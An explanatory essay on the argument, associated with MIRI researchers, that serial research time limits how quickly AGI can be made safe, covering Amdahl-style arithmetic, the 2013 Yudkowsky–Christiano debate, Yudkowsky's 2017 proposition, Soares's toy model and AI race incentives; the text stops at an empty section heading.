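# Serial development time as the binding constraint on safe AGI

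## What is serial research time, and why might it limit a safe AGI project?

Serial research time is the calendar time that research takes because some of its steps must wait for the results of others. If a chemist needs the result of one month-long experiment to design the next, the two experiments will take two months, and a second chemist can do little to shorten that. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argue that the hardest part of making very capable AI safe consists largely of such steps, so that a careful developer needs more years than a careless one and cannot avoid the extra years by adding money or staff.

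The AI they have in mind is artificial general intelligence (AGI). According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Shane Legg, later a founder of DeepMind, coined the name in 2001 without knowing it had been used before. Researchers still have no agreed way to measure AGI. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) informally defines it as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. MIRI's essay *The Problem* bases its definition on the goal of the leading AI companies, which is to build AI that can do anything a human can do. The differences between these definitions matter little for an argument about research time.

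A company building AGI can do capabilities research, which enables AI systems to do more, and alignment research, which tries to make them reliably pursue what their developers intend. MIRI fears that a company could finish the capabilities research and switch the system on before finishing the alignment research.

By MIRI's own account, Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the nonprofit in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Within about three years, he had concluded that aligning such an AI with human values would be a problem, and the institute changed course. Its researchers worked on the mathematical foundations of alignment from 2013 to 2018. By 2020, its leaders had become pessimistic that their research, or the field's, would succeed in time. MIRI now calls for a halt to AI development until someone has solved alignment.

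### Person-years and calendar years

Managers count labour in person-years, where one person-year is one person working for one year. Ten people working for a year and one person working for ten years both come to ten person-years and cost about the same, but the second takes ten times as long.

The classic treatment of this confusion between people and months is *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), a book on why software projects run late by Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system. OS/360 took perhaps 5,000 person-years between 1963 and 1966, with more than 1,000 people working on it at its peak. Even if people and months were interchangeable, a team of 200 would have needed 25 years. Doubling the number of reapers halves the time it takes to harvest a field, but bearing a child takes nine months however many women are assigned to it. Brooks thought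 many software tasks were more like pregnancy than harvesting, because debugging is sequential.

People can split parallelizable work, such as a harvest, into pieces and do them at the same time. Serial work, like a pregnancy, has a minimum duration however many people join, because each step needs the result of the one before. Most projects contain some of each.

### The arithmetic

Suppose a project contains S years of serial work and P person-years of work that people can divide. With N people it takes T calendar years, where

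T = S + P/N

Extra people shrink only the second term. Take S = 4 and P = 36:

| People (N) | Serial years | Years on the divisible work | Total years (T) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 36 | 40 |
| 9 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 36 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| 360 | 4 | 0.1 | 4.1 |

Suppose a project would take one person 40 years, and four of those years are serial work while the other 36 can be divided among any number of people. Adding eight people saves 32 years. Adding another 27 saves three more, and another 324 after that saves less than eleven months. No number of people can finish the project in under four years. Designers of parallel computers call this limit Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who presented the argument in 1967. The maximum speed-up from adding workers is the total work divided by the serial part, which here is 40/4, or tenfold, even though nine-tenths of the work divides perfectly.

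Real teams do worse than the formula. Newcomers need training, and people who share a job have to talk to one another. If everyone must coordinate with everyone else, Brooks pointed out, n people make n(n−1)/2 pairs, which is 630 pairs for a team of 36 and 64,620 for a team of 360. The pieces of work also have a smallest size. If the 36 person-years come as 36 jobs of a year each, the thirty-seventh person has nothing to do, and the project takes five years no matter how many more arrive. (Nate Soares of MIRI used indivisible pieces of this sort in a toy model of a 1,000-person-year alignment effort.)

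Faster researchers can do something that more researchers cannot. If everybody works k times as fast, on the serial and the divisible work alike, the whole sum shrinks:

T = (S + P/N)/k

If serial and divisible work both go ten times faster (k = 10), thirty-six people finish in half a year, and the floor drops from four years to about five months. The same team would need 4.1 years if only the divisible work sped up tenfold, compared with 1.4 years if only the serial work did. This difference matters in practice when the researchers are AI systems, because running more copies raises N, while k rises only if each copy gets through a chain of dependent steps sooner.

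### When time is the binding constraint

The phrase "binding constraint" comes from mathematical optimization, and economists use it for the obstacle that is actually holding a country back. In *Growth Diagnostics*, Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005) advised governments with the political strength for only a few of many possible reforms to start with the constraint whose easing would do the most good directly, which need not be the one that looks worst. For example, a country that taxes foreign borrowing very heavily may gain almost nothing by abolishing the tax if nobody wants to invest there.

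The research project works the same way. A lone researcher is short of labour, and adding one colleague shortens the project from 40 years to 22. For a team of 36, adding one more researcher saves about ten days, whereas eliminating a year of serial work would save a year.

To meet a deadline of D years, the project needs at least P/(D − S) people. That means 18 people for six years, 36 for five years, 72 for four and a half, and 360 for four years and five weeks. No team is large enough to finish in exactly four years. Calendar time is then the binding constraint, meaning that it runs out first and adding any other resource does not make the project succeed sooner.

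Suppose the deadline is three years. There are three ways out, and each changes a different term.

- Somebody finds a way to split part of the serial work. If two of the four serial years turn out to be divisible after all, S falls to 2 and P rises to 38, and 38 people finish in three years.
- The researchers get faster. Thirty-six people who work five-thirds as fast as before also finish in three years.
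- The deadline moves. With two more years, the original 36 people finish at the original speed.

Most of the disagreement over MIRI's argument is about which of these is available. MIRI has settled on moving the deadline, and others agree. *Ways to buy time*, a post from the online community around AI risk, urges more alignment researchers to leave technical work for projects that delay dangerous AI. In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that now has 1,386 signatures. It warns that the world may need "the option to buy time" and asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for it.

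When a manager takes none of these options, Brooks wrote, either someone tends to trim the task openly or the team trims it silently, "by hasty design and incomplete testing". Alignment work is an obvious thing for a hurried AI developer to trim, because the product will still run, and may still sell, with some of it missing.

### Three claims that people run together

"Safety takes longer" can mean at least three things: that a safe project has more work to do than a reckless one, that the extra work is serial, or that the project will run out of time for that serial work before it runs out of money, chips or talent. MIRI's conclusion depends on all three, and someone can accept one while rejecting the next.

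The claim that safety adds work is the easiest to grant. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, gives reasons that any engineer would recognize: extra code, extra testing, and not being able to do everything the fastest way. But more work does not always mean a later finish. For example, a reckless project with three years of serial work and 36 person-years of divisible work would take 36 people four years. If safety adds another 36 person-years, all of it testing that people can do in parallel, a careful project can hire 36 more people and also finish in four years, though with double the payroll. Extra work adds development time, as Yudkowsky's title claims, only if at least some of that work can't be divided or the project can't hire.

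If safety instead adds two years of theory that can't begin until everything else is done, the careful project takes six years with 36 people, and more than five however many people it has. But theorists who start on the first day and work alongside everyone else delay the finish only if their own chain of steps is the longest in the project. So serial alignment research delays the project only if it has to wait for the capabilities research or takes longer than that research does.

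A project that needs two extra years for theory may still be limited by something other than time. A developer with three years has time for the theory, but may still fail because the money runs out or because the person who might have had the crucial idea was working on something else. Whether time is the binding constraint depends on both the length of the serial work and the deadline, and nobody has measured either for AGI.

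### Why competition matters

The deadline comes largely from competitors. A developer's lead is the calendar time it has before they reach its current level. A developer with no rivals could spend six years on what a reckless one would do in four, delaying the benefits of AGI by two years. If a rival is one year behind, the lead is shorter than the two extra years the developer needs. It can build AGI with the theory half finished, or finish the theory while the rival builds AGI first, possibly without any theory. A larger budget would not remove the need for those two years, because the work is serial.

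People don't need bad character to be tempted to skip them. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published a model of an AI race in 2016. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), it shows how the value of arriving first can weaken the incentive to be safe. The same paper describes a newer model by Fudenberg and Koh, in which two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. The firms race perpetually when the risk is low. A high risk rules out racing, but pacing is harder to sustain if the firms can hide what their systems can do. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also raises concerns about secrecy, and about the fear that a winner could turn a technological lead into a decisive advantage. That fear could push otherwise responsible people to cut corners.

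*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some behavioural evidence too. People played a simplified race in which the unsafe option offered speed and a chance to catch up. Players who had fallen behind were more inclined to take it, and players also adjusted to what their opponent had just done. A game like this is weak evidence about companies with billions of dollars at stake. But the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* are closer to the real race, and they report that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

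Even people who want to slow AI development disagree about how long a lead would have to be. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent it on alignment. He wants them to coordinate so that nobody gives up a commercial advantage and the United States keeps its lead. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues that a year or two is far too little. He thinks very low risk would require a slowdown of many years, and that the US lead over China is nowhere near that long, so an international agreement is probably necessary. They disagree partly about how much alignment work remains and how fast AI could help with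 it, which the size of the lead does not settle.

Faster research may not solve the problem, because competitors may speed up too. If AI makes everyone's research ten times faster, the developer with a one-year lead and two extra years of serial alignment work can finish that work in about ten weeks. But its lead, if it consisted of a year's worth of research, shrinks to about five weeks. The developer is still late by the same proportion, and it gains on its rivals only if alignment research speeds up more than their capabilities research does. However, it now needs a rival or a government to wait five weeks instead of a year, which may be much easier to ask.

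## What exactly did MIRI's researchers claim?

MIRI's researchers made the argument in parts over several years. Eliezer Yudkowsky raised it in 2013 while asking whether economic growth is good news, and in 2017 he stated part of it as a proposition precise enough for readers to vote on. In 2022 Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, illustrated it with a numerical toy model and drew its most contentious conclusion, that a lot of well-meant alignment research does more harm than good.

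### 2013: is economic growth bad news?

Yudkowsky had grown up believing that economic growth accounts for most of the difference between modern life and the Middle Ages, and he still thought it excellent for a world that continues by steady technological progress. But he expected the future to depend on a race between "Friendly AI", his name for AI with goals that are good for people, and "unfriendly AI", which meant any other kind. Friendly AI seemed to him more mathematical and more dependent on insight, while the builders of unfriendly AI could more easily "cobble together lots of pieces". Many people can work on many pieces at once, so a richer world with more researchers would speed up unfriendly AI more. He thought unfriendly AI would probably also gain more from raw computing power.

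Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose unfriendly AI needs two years of serial work and 1,800 person-years of divisible work, and 100 people are working on it. They finish in 20 years. Friendly AI needs 15 years of serial work but only 40 person-years of divisible work, so its ten researchers finish in 19 years. If growth doubles both teams, unfriendly AI takes 11 years and friendly AI takes 17. Friendly AI then arrives six years after unfriendly AI instead of one year before it, even though both teams grew by the same proportion.

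The serial work Yudkowsky had in mind was a theory of stable self-improvement, an account of how an AI could keep rewriting itself without its goals drifting. He thought the depth of research this needed was the most likely reason for failure, and he would have preferred a deadline in 2055 to one in 2035. Economic growth would also bring more money and more geniuses to friendly AI, but unfriendly AI would get them as well. He was asking whether a good person with a chance to help growth along should take it, not proposing that anyone sabotage the economy.

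Paul Christiano, then a graduate student in theoretical computer science and later an alignment researcher at OpenAI, replied that the argument depends on five claims all being true. He didn't see how anyone could defend giving any of them more than an even chance. Yudkowsky responded with his own odds, treating the third and fourth claims as one.

| Claim | Christiano | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
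| Whether AI is friendly matters more to future welfare than anything else | At most 1 in 2 | 5:1 to 10:1 in favour |
| AI will come quite soon, and the relevant work has begun | At most 1 in 2 | Irrelevant |
| The outcome depends mainly on having a theory of stable goals, and the main difficulty of that theory is its serial depth | At most 1 in 2 for each half | 2:1 to 4:1 in favour of both |
| A bit more growth noticeably changes how parallel the relevant AI work is | At most 1 in 2 | 10:1 or better, given the first claim |

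Five 50% chances multiply to about 3%, and Christiano put the whole chain below 1%. Yudkowsky's odds multiply to between 51% and 66%. Yudkowsky also objected to the method, arguing that anyone can make an event look improbable by listing many steps and leaving out the other routes to it. He thought a sceptic could have done this to the moon landing. Christiano answered that Yudkowsky's story really was specific, and that it could be wrong in many ways that don't form a chain.

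They also disagreed about whether the size of the effect mattered. Christiano guessed that a year of 1% higher productivity would make the future 0.002% worse if the whole story were true, or 0.00002% worse after allowing for how unlikely he found it. He expected growth to do several orders of magnitude more good than that just by reducing the risk of war. He argued that growth speeds up what people are trying to do, but speeds up wars and accidents less, and ageing and natural disasters not at all, so it helps as long as people are mostly trying to do good things. Yudkowsky said he needed only the sign of the effect. He asked for one concrete scenario in which faster growth helps once AI is near. Christiano suggested that better-educated people might correctly decide to delay running a dangerous system. Yudkowsky asked why growth would improve that decision rather than just make it happen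 sooner.

Christiano seems to have the better case on growth. World economic growth is an imprecise way to influence AI research because it changes too many other things at the same time. But the claim about serial work doesn't depend on growth. If "growth" is replaced with "more money for AI companies", the last row of the table becomes easy to accept. That leaves the third row, which Yudkowsky called the main weak point of his argument. Christiano disputed that row too, arguing that nobody would say putting more people on a dam makes them less likely to understand it before they finish, on the grounds that someone will stumble on an ad hoc way to build it. That is true of dams, but developers of large neural networks can fairly be described as having stumbled on ad hoc methods and understood them later, if at all.

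Another participant, the cryptographer Wei Dai, reached Yudkowsky's conclusion without assuming that any of the work must be done serially. Suppose unfriendly AI takes 1,000 units of work and gets 10 a year, while friendly AI takes 2,000 and gets one. With no growth, unfriendly AI arrives in 100 years. If both efforts grow by 5% a year, it arrives in about 37. Friendly AI is 5% finished at that point in either case, but growth removes 63 years in which something outside the model, such as a change in public attitudes, could have changed the outcome. Because this argument is about calendar time, someone could accept it while thinking all alignment research is perfectly divisible.

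Katja Grace, who went on to lead the research project AI Impacts, granted Yudkowsky's other assumptions but argued that he had the effect of growth backwards. If the economy grows and the population doesn't, each person gets more done in a lifetime. One researcher can then do in sequence what several would have done in parallel, and fewer projects pass to a newcomer who has to start without the previous researcher's knowledge. Growth is therefore like slowing time down, she argued, because everyone can fit more into a year. Her examples were robotic cars and better coffee lids, which save researchers time they would lose to traffic and spills.

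In the formula T = (S + P/N)/k, Yudkowsky assumed that growth raises N, the number of researchers, while Grace assumed that it raises k, their speed. If k rises equally for everyone, both projects finish sooner by the same proportion, and the project that is harder to divide among researchers gains only from the reduced turnover. That benefit is smaller than Grace's argument suggests at first, but it is enough to remove the harm Yudkowsky predicted. Coffee lids can't raise k very far, however, because they only give a researcher more hours to think, and the day has 24. Grace allowed that growth might speed up most activities without speeding up thought, but saw no obvious reason to believe it.

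Other readers questioned whether work on unfriendly AI can be done in parallel so easily. One pointed out that the semiconductor industry already had all the money it could use, so serial steps were more likely to limit its progress than progress in the tiny field of friendly AI, where a few extra salaries could still make a large difference. If chips set the pace of AI, unfriendly AI could depend more on serial work than friendly AI, the reverse of Yudkowsky's comparison.

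### 2017: half as long again, or two years

Four years later, Yudkowsky was arguing with people who accepted that a highly intelligent AI could have almost any goal, but who doubted that a safe one would take much longer to build. He compared two projects with access to the same ideas and discoveries about AGI capabilities, and to similar computing resources. The careful project hurries where it can while keeping its chance of success above 25%. The other takes every possible shortcut and ends up with a superintelligence that is neither aligned nor limited in what it can do.

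The proposition is that in the ordinary case the careful project needs "at least 50% longer serial time to complete" than the reckless one, or two years longer, whichever is less. If the reckless project takes one year, the careful one takes at least 18 months. If the reckless project takes four years, the careful one takes at least six. Beyond that, the minimum delay stays at two years, which is only 20% for a ten-year project. The claim is modest, and a project counts as careful even if it fails nearly three times in four.

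Yudkowsky specified that both projects have the same ideas, so the careful one can't win by having better ones. He set no such condition on staff, which leaves open whether the careful project could avoid some of the delay by hiring more people.

Much of his case rests on comparisons with ordinary engineering. He listed six demands that, in his experience, commonly add at least half again to development time, including safety of any kind, avoiding a single catastrophic failure, and working properly in situations that nobody can test in advance. An aligned AGI has to meet all of them. His examples include:

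- a space probe that nobody can repair after launch, which needs extraordinary checking beforehand
- NASA software that is almost free of bugs and costs 100 times as much per line
- the OpenBSD operating system, whose developers accepted a smaller system and slower approval of code for the sake of security
- surgery on people, compared with equally complex operations on large plants that the surgeon may kill 10% of the time

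These examples make it hard to believe that safety requires no extra resources, but they are weaker evidence that it requires extra time. NASA's hundredfold premium is in money, some of which pays for reviewers who can work simultaneously. The surgeon is a better example, since adding surgeons doesn't shorten an operation much. Yudkowsky gave no measured durations for any of the examples and presented the 50% figure as general knowledge.

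Yudkowsky also argued that people underestimate AI problems. Early researchers assigned computer vision to two undergraduates as a summer project. He recalled an experiment in which students made much the same predictions for their projects' best case as for the average case, and the actual results were slightly worse than their worst-case predictions. But the managers of a reckless AI project will be too optimistic as well, so the bias supports a longer delay only if it is larger for alignment. Yudkowsky had reason to think it is, because general intelligence might solve problems like vision without separate work but wouldn't supply the right goals, so somebody would still have to solve alignment separately.

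His more detailed case is a list of things a careful project would have to do. He didn't sort them by whether more people would help, but that is fairly clear for most of them.

| Extra work for the careful project | Could more staff absorb the delay? |
|---|---|
| Building tools for transparency and monitoring, including a second AI to inspect the first | Mostly, since separate teams can build separate tools |
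| Doing by hand some of what a reckless project gets from the AI's self-improvement | Partly, unless each improvement builds on the last |
| Checking each new optimization method before anyone uses it | Mostly, though each method still waits for its own review |
| Keeping off commercial cloud computing | Money absorbs it, because the project can buy its own machines |
| Testing components more thoroughly | Yes |
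| Testing the whole system for longer | Hardly, because every repair calls for another test |
| Requiring a person to approve the AI's major steps | Not within a single task, where the AI waits for each approval |
| Questioning the AI at length before it acts, while programmers slow it down to read its thoughts | Hardly, because later questions depend on earlier answers |
| Stopping to find the cause of anything strange, instead of patching until the system runs | Hardly, because the rest of the project waits for the diagnosis |

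Roughly half the list is work that a rich project could give to additional people. So is a good part of what Yudkowsky called overengineering. Nobody knew beforehand that the O-rings would be the part of the Space Shuttle to fail, and a project that can't tell which part of its AI will fail has to strengthen every part. That means many more parts need work, and different people can work on different ones.

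The serial half is mostly waiting and repetition, so its length depends on the number and length of the rounds. Two years is enough for 104 week-long rounds or eight three-month rounds. If the team can cut each week-long round to a day, 104 rounds take less than four months. The 2017 proposition could therefore be true of a project with slow tests but false of one with fast tests, even if both do everything on the list.

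Most of this serial work also comes late, because developers can't question an AGI before deployment, or test the whole system, until they have built it. By contrast, researchers could start immediately on the theory Yudkowsky wanted in 2013, and every year of delay to AGI gave them another year to work on it. A developer worried about the 2017 list therefore needs a lead, or an agreement to pause, at the end of development, whereas someone worried about the theory would want AGI to arrive later, which is what Soares emphasized.

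### 2022: Soares's toy model

Soares asked readers to suppose that aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 come in five-year pieces that people can do in parallel, so 180 people could finish them in five years. (More realistically, he thought, it would take 1,800 people ten years, with a tenth of them doing the job correctly half the time.) The other 100 come in four 25-year pieces, and nobody can finish any of these faster.

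Four people can work on the four long chunks at the same time, so the whole effort takes at least 25 years. Forty people can finish in that time if four take the long chunks and the other 36 do five short pieces each, and adding more people would not make it any faster.

Now suppose that AGI is 26 years away, so the researchers would finish with a year to spare. Somebody offers to complete all 900 person-years of the divisible work, in exchange for bringing AGI forward by two years. Soares called this trade "a death sentence". When AGI arrives after 24 years, 996 of the 1,000 person-years are done, but each of the four long chunks still needs another year.

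The bargain is fatal only if the divisible work would have been finished anyway and the deadline is close to the minimum time the serial work needs. A field of ten people would be short of labour as well as time. It would need a century to do 1,000 person-years of work, so it would miss a 26-year deadline even if it refused the bargain. Losing two years would still leave plenty of time if AGI were 40 years off, and if AGI were ten years off, the serial work couldn't be finished in any case.

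The example also depends on the four chunks being able to run in parallel. If each had to wait for the one before, the work would take at least 100 years, and ten people would be enough to finish it in that time. The researchers would be one year into the second chunk if AGI arrived in 26 years, and still on the first if it arrived in 24. They would fail either way, so a two-year acceleration would do no further damage. Assuming that alignment work is more serial therefore weakens the case against small accelerations, but it strengthens the case for a halt lasting generations.

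One reader asked Soares to put numbers on the harm, since nearly everything anybody does moves the date of AGI a little. Nobody knows when the alignment work would finish relative to AGI, but the toy model can give an estimate if we assume that any moment from 20 years too late to 20 years early is equally likely. Bringing AGI forward by two years then lowers the chance of success by five percentage points, and bringing it forward by a month lowers it by about 0.2 points. To do more good than harm, a research project that speeds up AGI by a month would have to raise the chance by more than that through its alignment results, which some projects might do. The 40-year range is invented, and a narrower one centred on the deadline would make the loss from each month larger.

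Soares thought few projects passed this test. He had often heard researchers say that their work advanced capabilities but was good on balance because it advanced alignment more, for example by two units for every unit of capabilities. He thought most of them were using up serial time to make progress on alignment work that could be done in parallel, which wasn't the bottleneck. He was fairly confident that a large share of the people who justified their capabilities research at companies such as OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic as helping alignment were doing net harm.

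He criticized alignment research that might speed up AGI, but made an exception for some work on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of what it is to have goals and pursue them. This was partly because its progress seemed more serial. He also thought the people doing it were less likely to publish record-breaking AI systems, and mainstream researchers were less likely to pick up anything that leaked. He still advised caution about publishing. He therefore judged a project by the kind of alignment progress it made for the time it used. Someone who thinks experiments on existing systems are the bottleneck could apply the same test and fund the projects he opposed.

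### Would alignment be easier with an advanced system to study?

Soares wrote out a reply that many capabilities researchers give, as a dialogue with an "uncharacteristically conscientious" one. This researcher plans to stop at the brink of AGI, and expects that by then the world will have an artificial mind to examine, the best scientists will take the problem seriously, and solving it will be profitable. Even if few calendar years remain, the researcher expects them to contain a great many researcher-years.

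Soares doubted that the world would behave so sensibly. He expected several groups to get close to AGI at about the same time, and secrets to leak. But even if the researcher was right about all this, he argued, adding many people helps only if little of the remaining work is serial. If the field needs to rebuild its basic concepts three times before it understands the problem clearly, it won't manage that in five years, however many people are working on it.

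This is a good answer to someone who is counting researcher-years, but a weaker one to someone who thinks some of the serial steps require the advanced system. If the next step is an experiment that needs a near-AGI, theorists who start 20 years early will spend much of that time waiting or building on guesses that the experiment later refutes. The toy model can't represent this, because its chunks can all begin on the first day. Soares did allow for some work that depends on an advanced system, imagining many people studying the first artificial mind and gradually working out how it thinks, but he counted that as the clearest example of work that can be split among many people.

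### Does speeding everything up use up alignment time?

Christiano has long been less worried than MIRI about how soon AGI arrives. According to notes by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, he thought in 2015 that faster AI might leave society less prepared, but that other considerations offset this, including the chance to use AI against other threats to human survival. He was highly uncertain about the net effect.

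*Paul Christiano on whether we should leave a helpful message for future* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019) is an interview in which Christiano was asked what would happen if all AI progress, in both safety and capabilities, went 20% faster. He answered that it "doesn't matter that much from an alignment perspective", since it would mostly make everything happen sooner. He thought the main benefit would go to people and animals alive over the next hundred years, and that the long-term effect would be roughly neutral. He also thought researchers could do a lot of good by being selective about which problems they work on, because some work changes how AI development goes, although most affects only its timing.

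In *Kohli episode discussion in 80K's Christiano interview* (2019), Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, posted a cleaner transcript and disagreed. He would have taken news of faster progress across the board as bad.

Part of this disagreement comes from the word "everything". In Soares's example, alignment needs 25 years of serial work and AGI is 26 years away. If all research really goes 20% faster, including the serial part, the alignment work takes 20.8 years and AGI arrives in 21.7, so the researchers still finish ten months early. If the speed-up comes from hiring, AGI may arrive in 21.7 years while the serial work still takes 25. Christiano's answer fits the first case, which is the one the interviewer described. MIRI's researchers expect the second, because a boom in AI brings in people and money, which don't shorten the serial work.

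They also disagree about the odds of success. In the same interview, Christiano thought it more likely than not that people would find a good solution, and put the chance of losing most of the future's value at tens of percent. Bensinger objected to his suggestion that things might well turn out fine even without effort from people concerned about the long term. If alignment work will probably finish years before it is needed, losing a few months is unlikely to change the outcome. Soares thinks the margin is thin or already negative, so he could reasonably worry more about anything that shortens it, unless he thinks alignment would fail at any plausible AGI arrival date.

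Christiano also argued that faster progress now can mean slower progress later. He told Wiblin and Harris that if developers already use the available computing power about as well as they can, later progress should be steadier, but that if they hold back until AI can obviously replace a lot of human labour, investment will rush in and progress will come in a burst. People in the field call the potential left untapped in the meantime an overhang.

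In 2023 he put rough numbers on this for language model agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks in many steps. He guessed that speeding up AI by one day through better agents would slow later progress by half a day, because somebody would already have made the easy improvements. He also guessed that a day when AI systems are very powerful is worth about twice as much for safety as a day now. On those numbers, the half day gained later exactly offsets the day lost now, so he was ambivalent. He considered a later slowdown of anything from zero to nine-tenths of a day plausible, and at the top of that range speeding up agents is clearly good. He thought the same argument applied to some extent to most AI investment at the time, such as buying up chips early. Only speeding up every kind of AI work at once would cause no later slowdown.

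*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, by the AI safety company Conjecture, rejects this kind of reasoning. It singles out two common defences of capabilities work: that others would soon do the same thing anyway, and that it is better to use up an overhang early. It argues that the downsides are much larger than they look, and that a merely plausible argument isn't enough to justify advancing AI. Christiano's numbers, which he offered as guesses, wouldn't meet that standard.

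Soares's toy model gives a more specific reason to refuse the trade. A chunk that takes 25 years takes 25 years whenever those years fall, so giving up a day now for half a day later loses half a day. Christiano's late days are worth double only if researchers can get through the serial steps faster then, perhaps because they have the right system to experiment on or because AI does some of the thinking. More people and money alone would not make late days worth more to the long chunks than the days the field has already used.

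## Why would the hardest alignment work resist being divided among people?

Soares's toy model assumes four pieces of work that take 25 years each. His reasons for expecting such pieces in alignment come from the history of mathematics and physics and from watching his own field. He thinks new concepts tend to come from one person thinking for years, and that fields often need a new generation to replace flawed ideas. He also thinks the best alignment researchers pursue such different directions that they can't speed one another up.

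### Years of thought by one person

Soares finds it hard to imagine anything like Einstein's general theory of relativity, or Grothendieck's reworking of algebraic geometry, without a researcher who retreats "to a mountain lair for a handful of years". Work like this changes the basic concepts of a subject, and it is hard to divide because each concept depends on the others. If two people each redesign half the concepts, neither can tell whether their half works until they see the other, and a late change to either half may spoil both.

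Einstein and Grothendieck both had help. Einstein worked on general relativity from 1907 to 1915, and in 1912 his friend Marcel Grossmann introduced him to the geometry he needed. Grothendieck ran a seminar of talented colleagues and students, and wrote his main treatise with Jean Dieudonné. But these people were helping with one man's programme rather than pursuing their own. Soares guesses that a like-minded colleague or two, plus good practical support, could make a lead researcher about twice as fast.

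### Waiting for a new generation

Soares argues from history that technical fields often grow up around subtly wrong concepts. The people who built the field think in those concepts and rarely escape them. Their students inherit enough technical machinery to see where the concepts fail, and are young enough to find a different approach. He sees this pattern in mathematical analysis, metamathematics and quantum physics, and quotes Max Planck's remark that a new scientific truth triumphs because its opponents eventually die. If the three rounds of rebuilding he imagined for alignment fitted into 25 years, each would take about eight years, which he considers optimistic.

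The history of quantum physics supports his claim fairly well. Planck introduced the quantum in 1900, and physicists spent 25 years attaching it to the old mechanics before a consistent theory arrived in 1925 and 1926, largely from people in their twenties such as Werner Heisenberg and Paul Dirac. But Erwin Schrödinger was 38 when he found an equivalent theory, within months of Heisenberg. Physicists had also used the intervening years to collect measurements that the old theory couldn't explain. If progress depends on a fresh start and the right data, a field might get both faster by recruiting outsiders and running experiments than by waiting for a new generation.

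One reader who agreed with Soares thought that difficult new fields usually take 30 to 40 years to mature, that alignment was 10 to 15 years old, and that nobody had ever sped up the process. By those figures, alignment needed another 15 to 30 years. Another reader wanted somebody to list important discoveries and check how researchers had made each one. Without such a list, the evidence is a handful of famous cases, which may overstate the role of individuals because fame tends to go to them.

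### Researchers who don't stack

In a later post, Soares described researchers as "stacking" if four times as many highly skilled ones finish the job in about a quarter of the time. He didn't think this was true of alignment researchers who can open up a promising direction, as opposed to those who make incremental progress along an existing one. In his view, Yudkowsky's and Christiano's programmes gained nothing from each other, and the arrival of John Wentworth, another independent theorist, didn't really speed up either programme. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of learning agents, overlapped with none of them.

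His explanation is that the space of possible approaches is enormous and most people can't make progress in it without an intuition to follow. People with a promising intuition are rare, so the next one will probably work in a new direction. He thought this was healthy, and normal for a young field, but a reason to worry about time. He had also tried several ways to get more than one lead researcher to work in the same direction. All had failed, though he allowed that someone else might succeed.

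He didn't describe these attempts, so it is hard to judge how much evidence they provide. One reader objected that people who are good at mathematics shouldn't expect to also be good at coordinating teams, and that even professional managers fail repeatedly. Another, who had worked in academia, guessed that among pairs of competent researchers interested in the same topic, only between one in 200 and one in 1,000 have similar enough outlooks and get on well enough to make each other more productive.

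If that guess is right, the chance of even one good match among ten researchers, who make 45 pairs, is between 4% and 20%. A hundred researchers make 4,950 pairs, which should contain between five and 25 good matches. In a field of 1,000, the average researcher would have between one and five suitable partners. Brooks saw the rapid growth in pairs as a burden on large teams, but here it helps a large field, as long as people can find one another. The failure to stack that Soares observed among a few leading thinkers could therefore be due to how few there were.

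### The arithmetic of separate paths

Soares illustrated the problem with a deliberately crude model in which every lead researcher's approach would succeed, but only after 30 years. A hundred researchers would then take as long as one, and starting ten years later would delay a researcher's success by ten years.

Real paths differ in length, which gives extra researchers something to contribute. Suppose each path is equally likely to take any time from 20 to 60 years, and nobody knows in advance which paths are short. The field needs only one success, so the shortest path that anybody is on decides the date. The chance that a given path takes longer than t years (for t between 20 and 60) is (60 − t)/40, and the chance that all N paths do is that fraction raised to the power N. Adding up these chances over time gives the expected wait for the first success:

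expected years = 20 + 40/(N + 1)

| Researchers (N) | Expected years on separate paths | Expected years if they stacked perfectly | Chance of a success within 26 years on separate paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 15% |
| 4 | 28 | 10 | 48% |
| 9 | 24 | 4.4 | 77% |
| 39 | 21 | 1 | 99.8% |

Increasing the number of researchers from one to four saves 12 years, but increasing it from nine to 39 saves only three. No number of researchers can finish the work in under 20 years.

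Adding researchers seems to improve the chance of meeting a deadline more than it improves the average completion time. If AGI is 26 years away, as in Soares's earlier example, nine researchers are five times as likely as one to finish in time, even though none of them speeds up the others. But if AGI is 19 years away, they all fail, however many there are. Recruiting more researchers is therefore very useful, but only if the deadline leaves enough time for the shortest possible path.

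One reader suggested an exponential distribution instead, under which a researcher who hasn't yet succeeded always has the same chance of succeeding in the coming year. If the average path takes 30 years, N researchers can then expect a first success after 30/N years, as if their years of work added together. This distribution has no minimum time, so someone could solve alignment in their first month. That seems unlikely for work that involves rebuilding a field's concepts, but nobody knows whether the minimum is 20 years or two.

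All these versions assume that every path succeeds. If only one in ten does, extra researchers mainly raise the chance that anyone succeeds, from 10% with one researcher to 65% with ten and 96% with 30. Several readers thought this was closer to the truth and argued that the field should spread out first and join forces once a direction looks promising, in which case not stacking is the right policy for now.

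The model also leaves out what researchers learn from one another's failures. A newcomer who can read about ten abandoned approaches has a better idea of where to look, so later paths should be shorter. Soares made a similar point but found it less comforting, because the first generation may be unable to see the workable paths. If newcomers need the results of earlier failures, they have to wait for them, which makes part of the search serial too.

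### Speeding up the lead researcher

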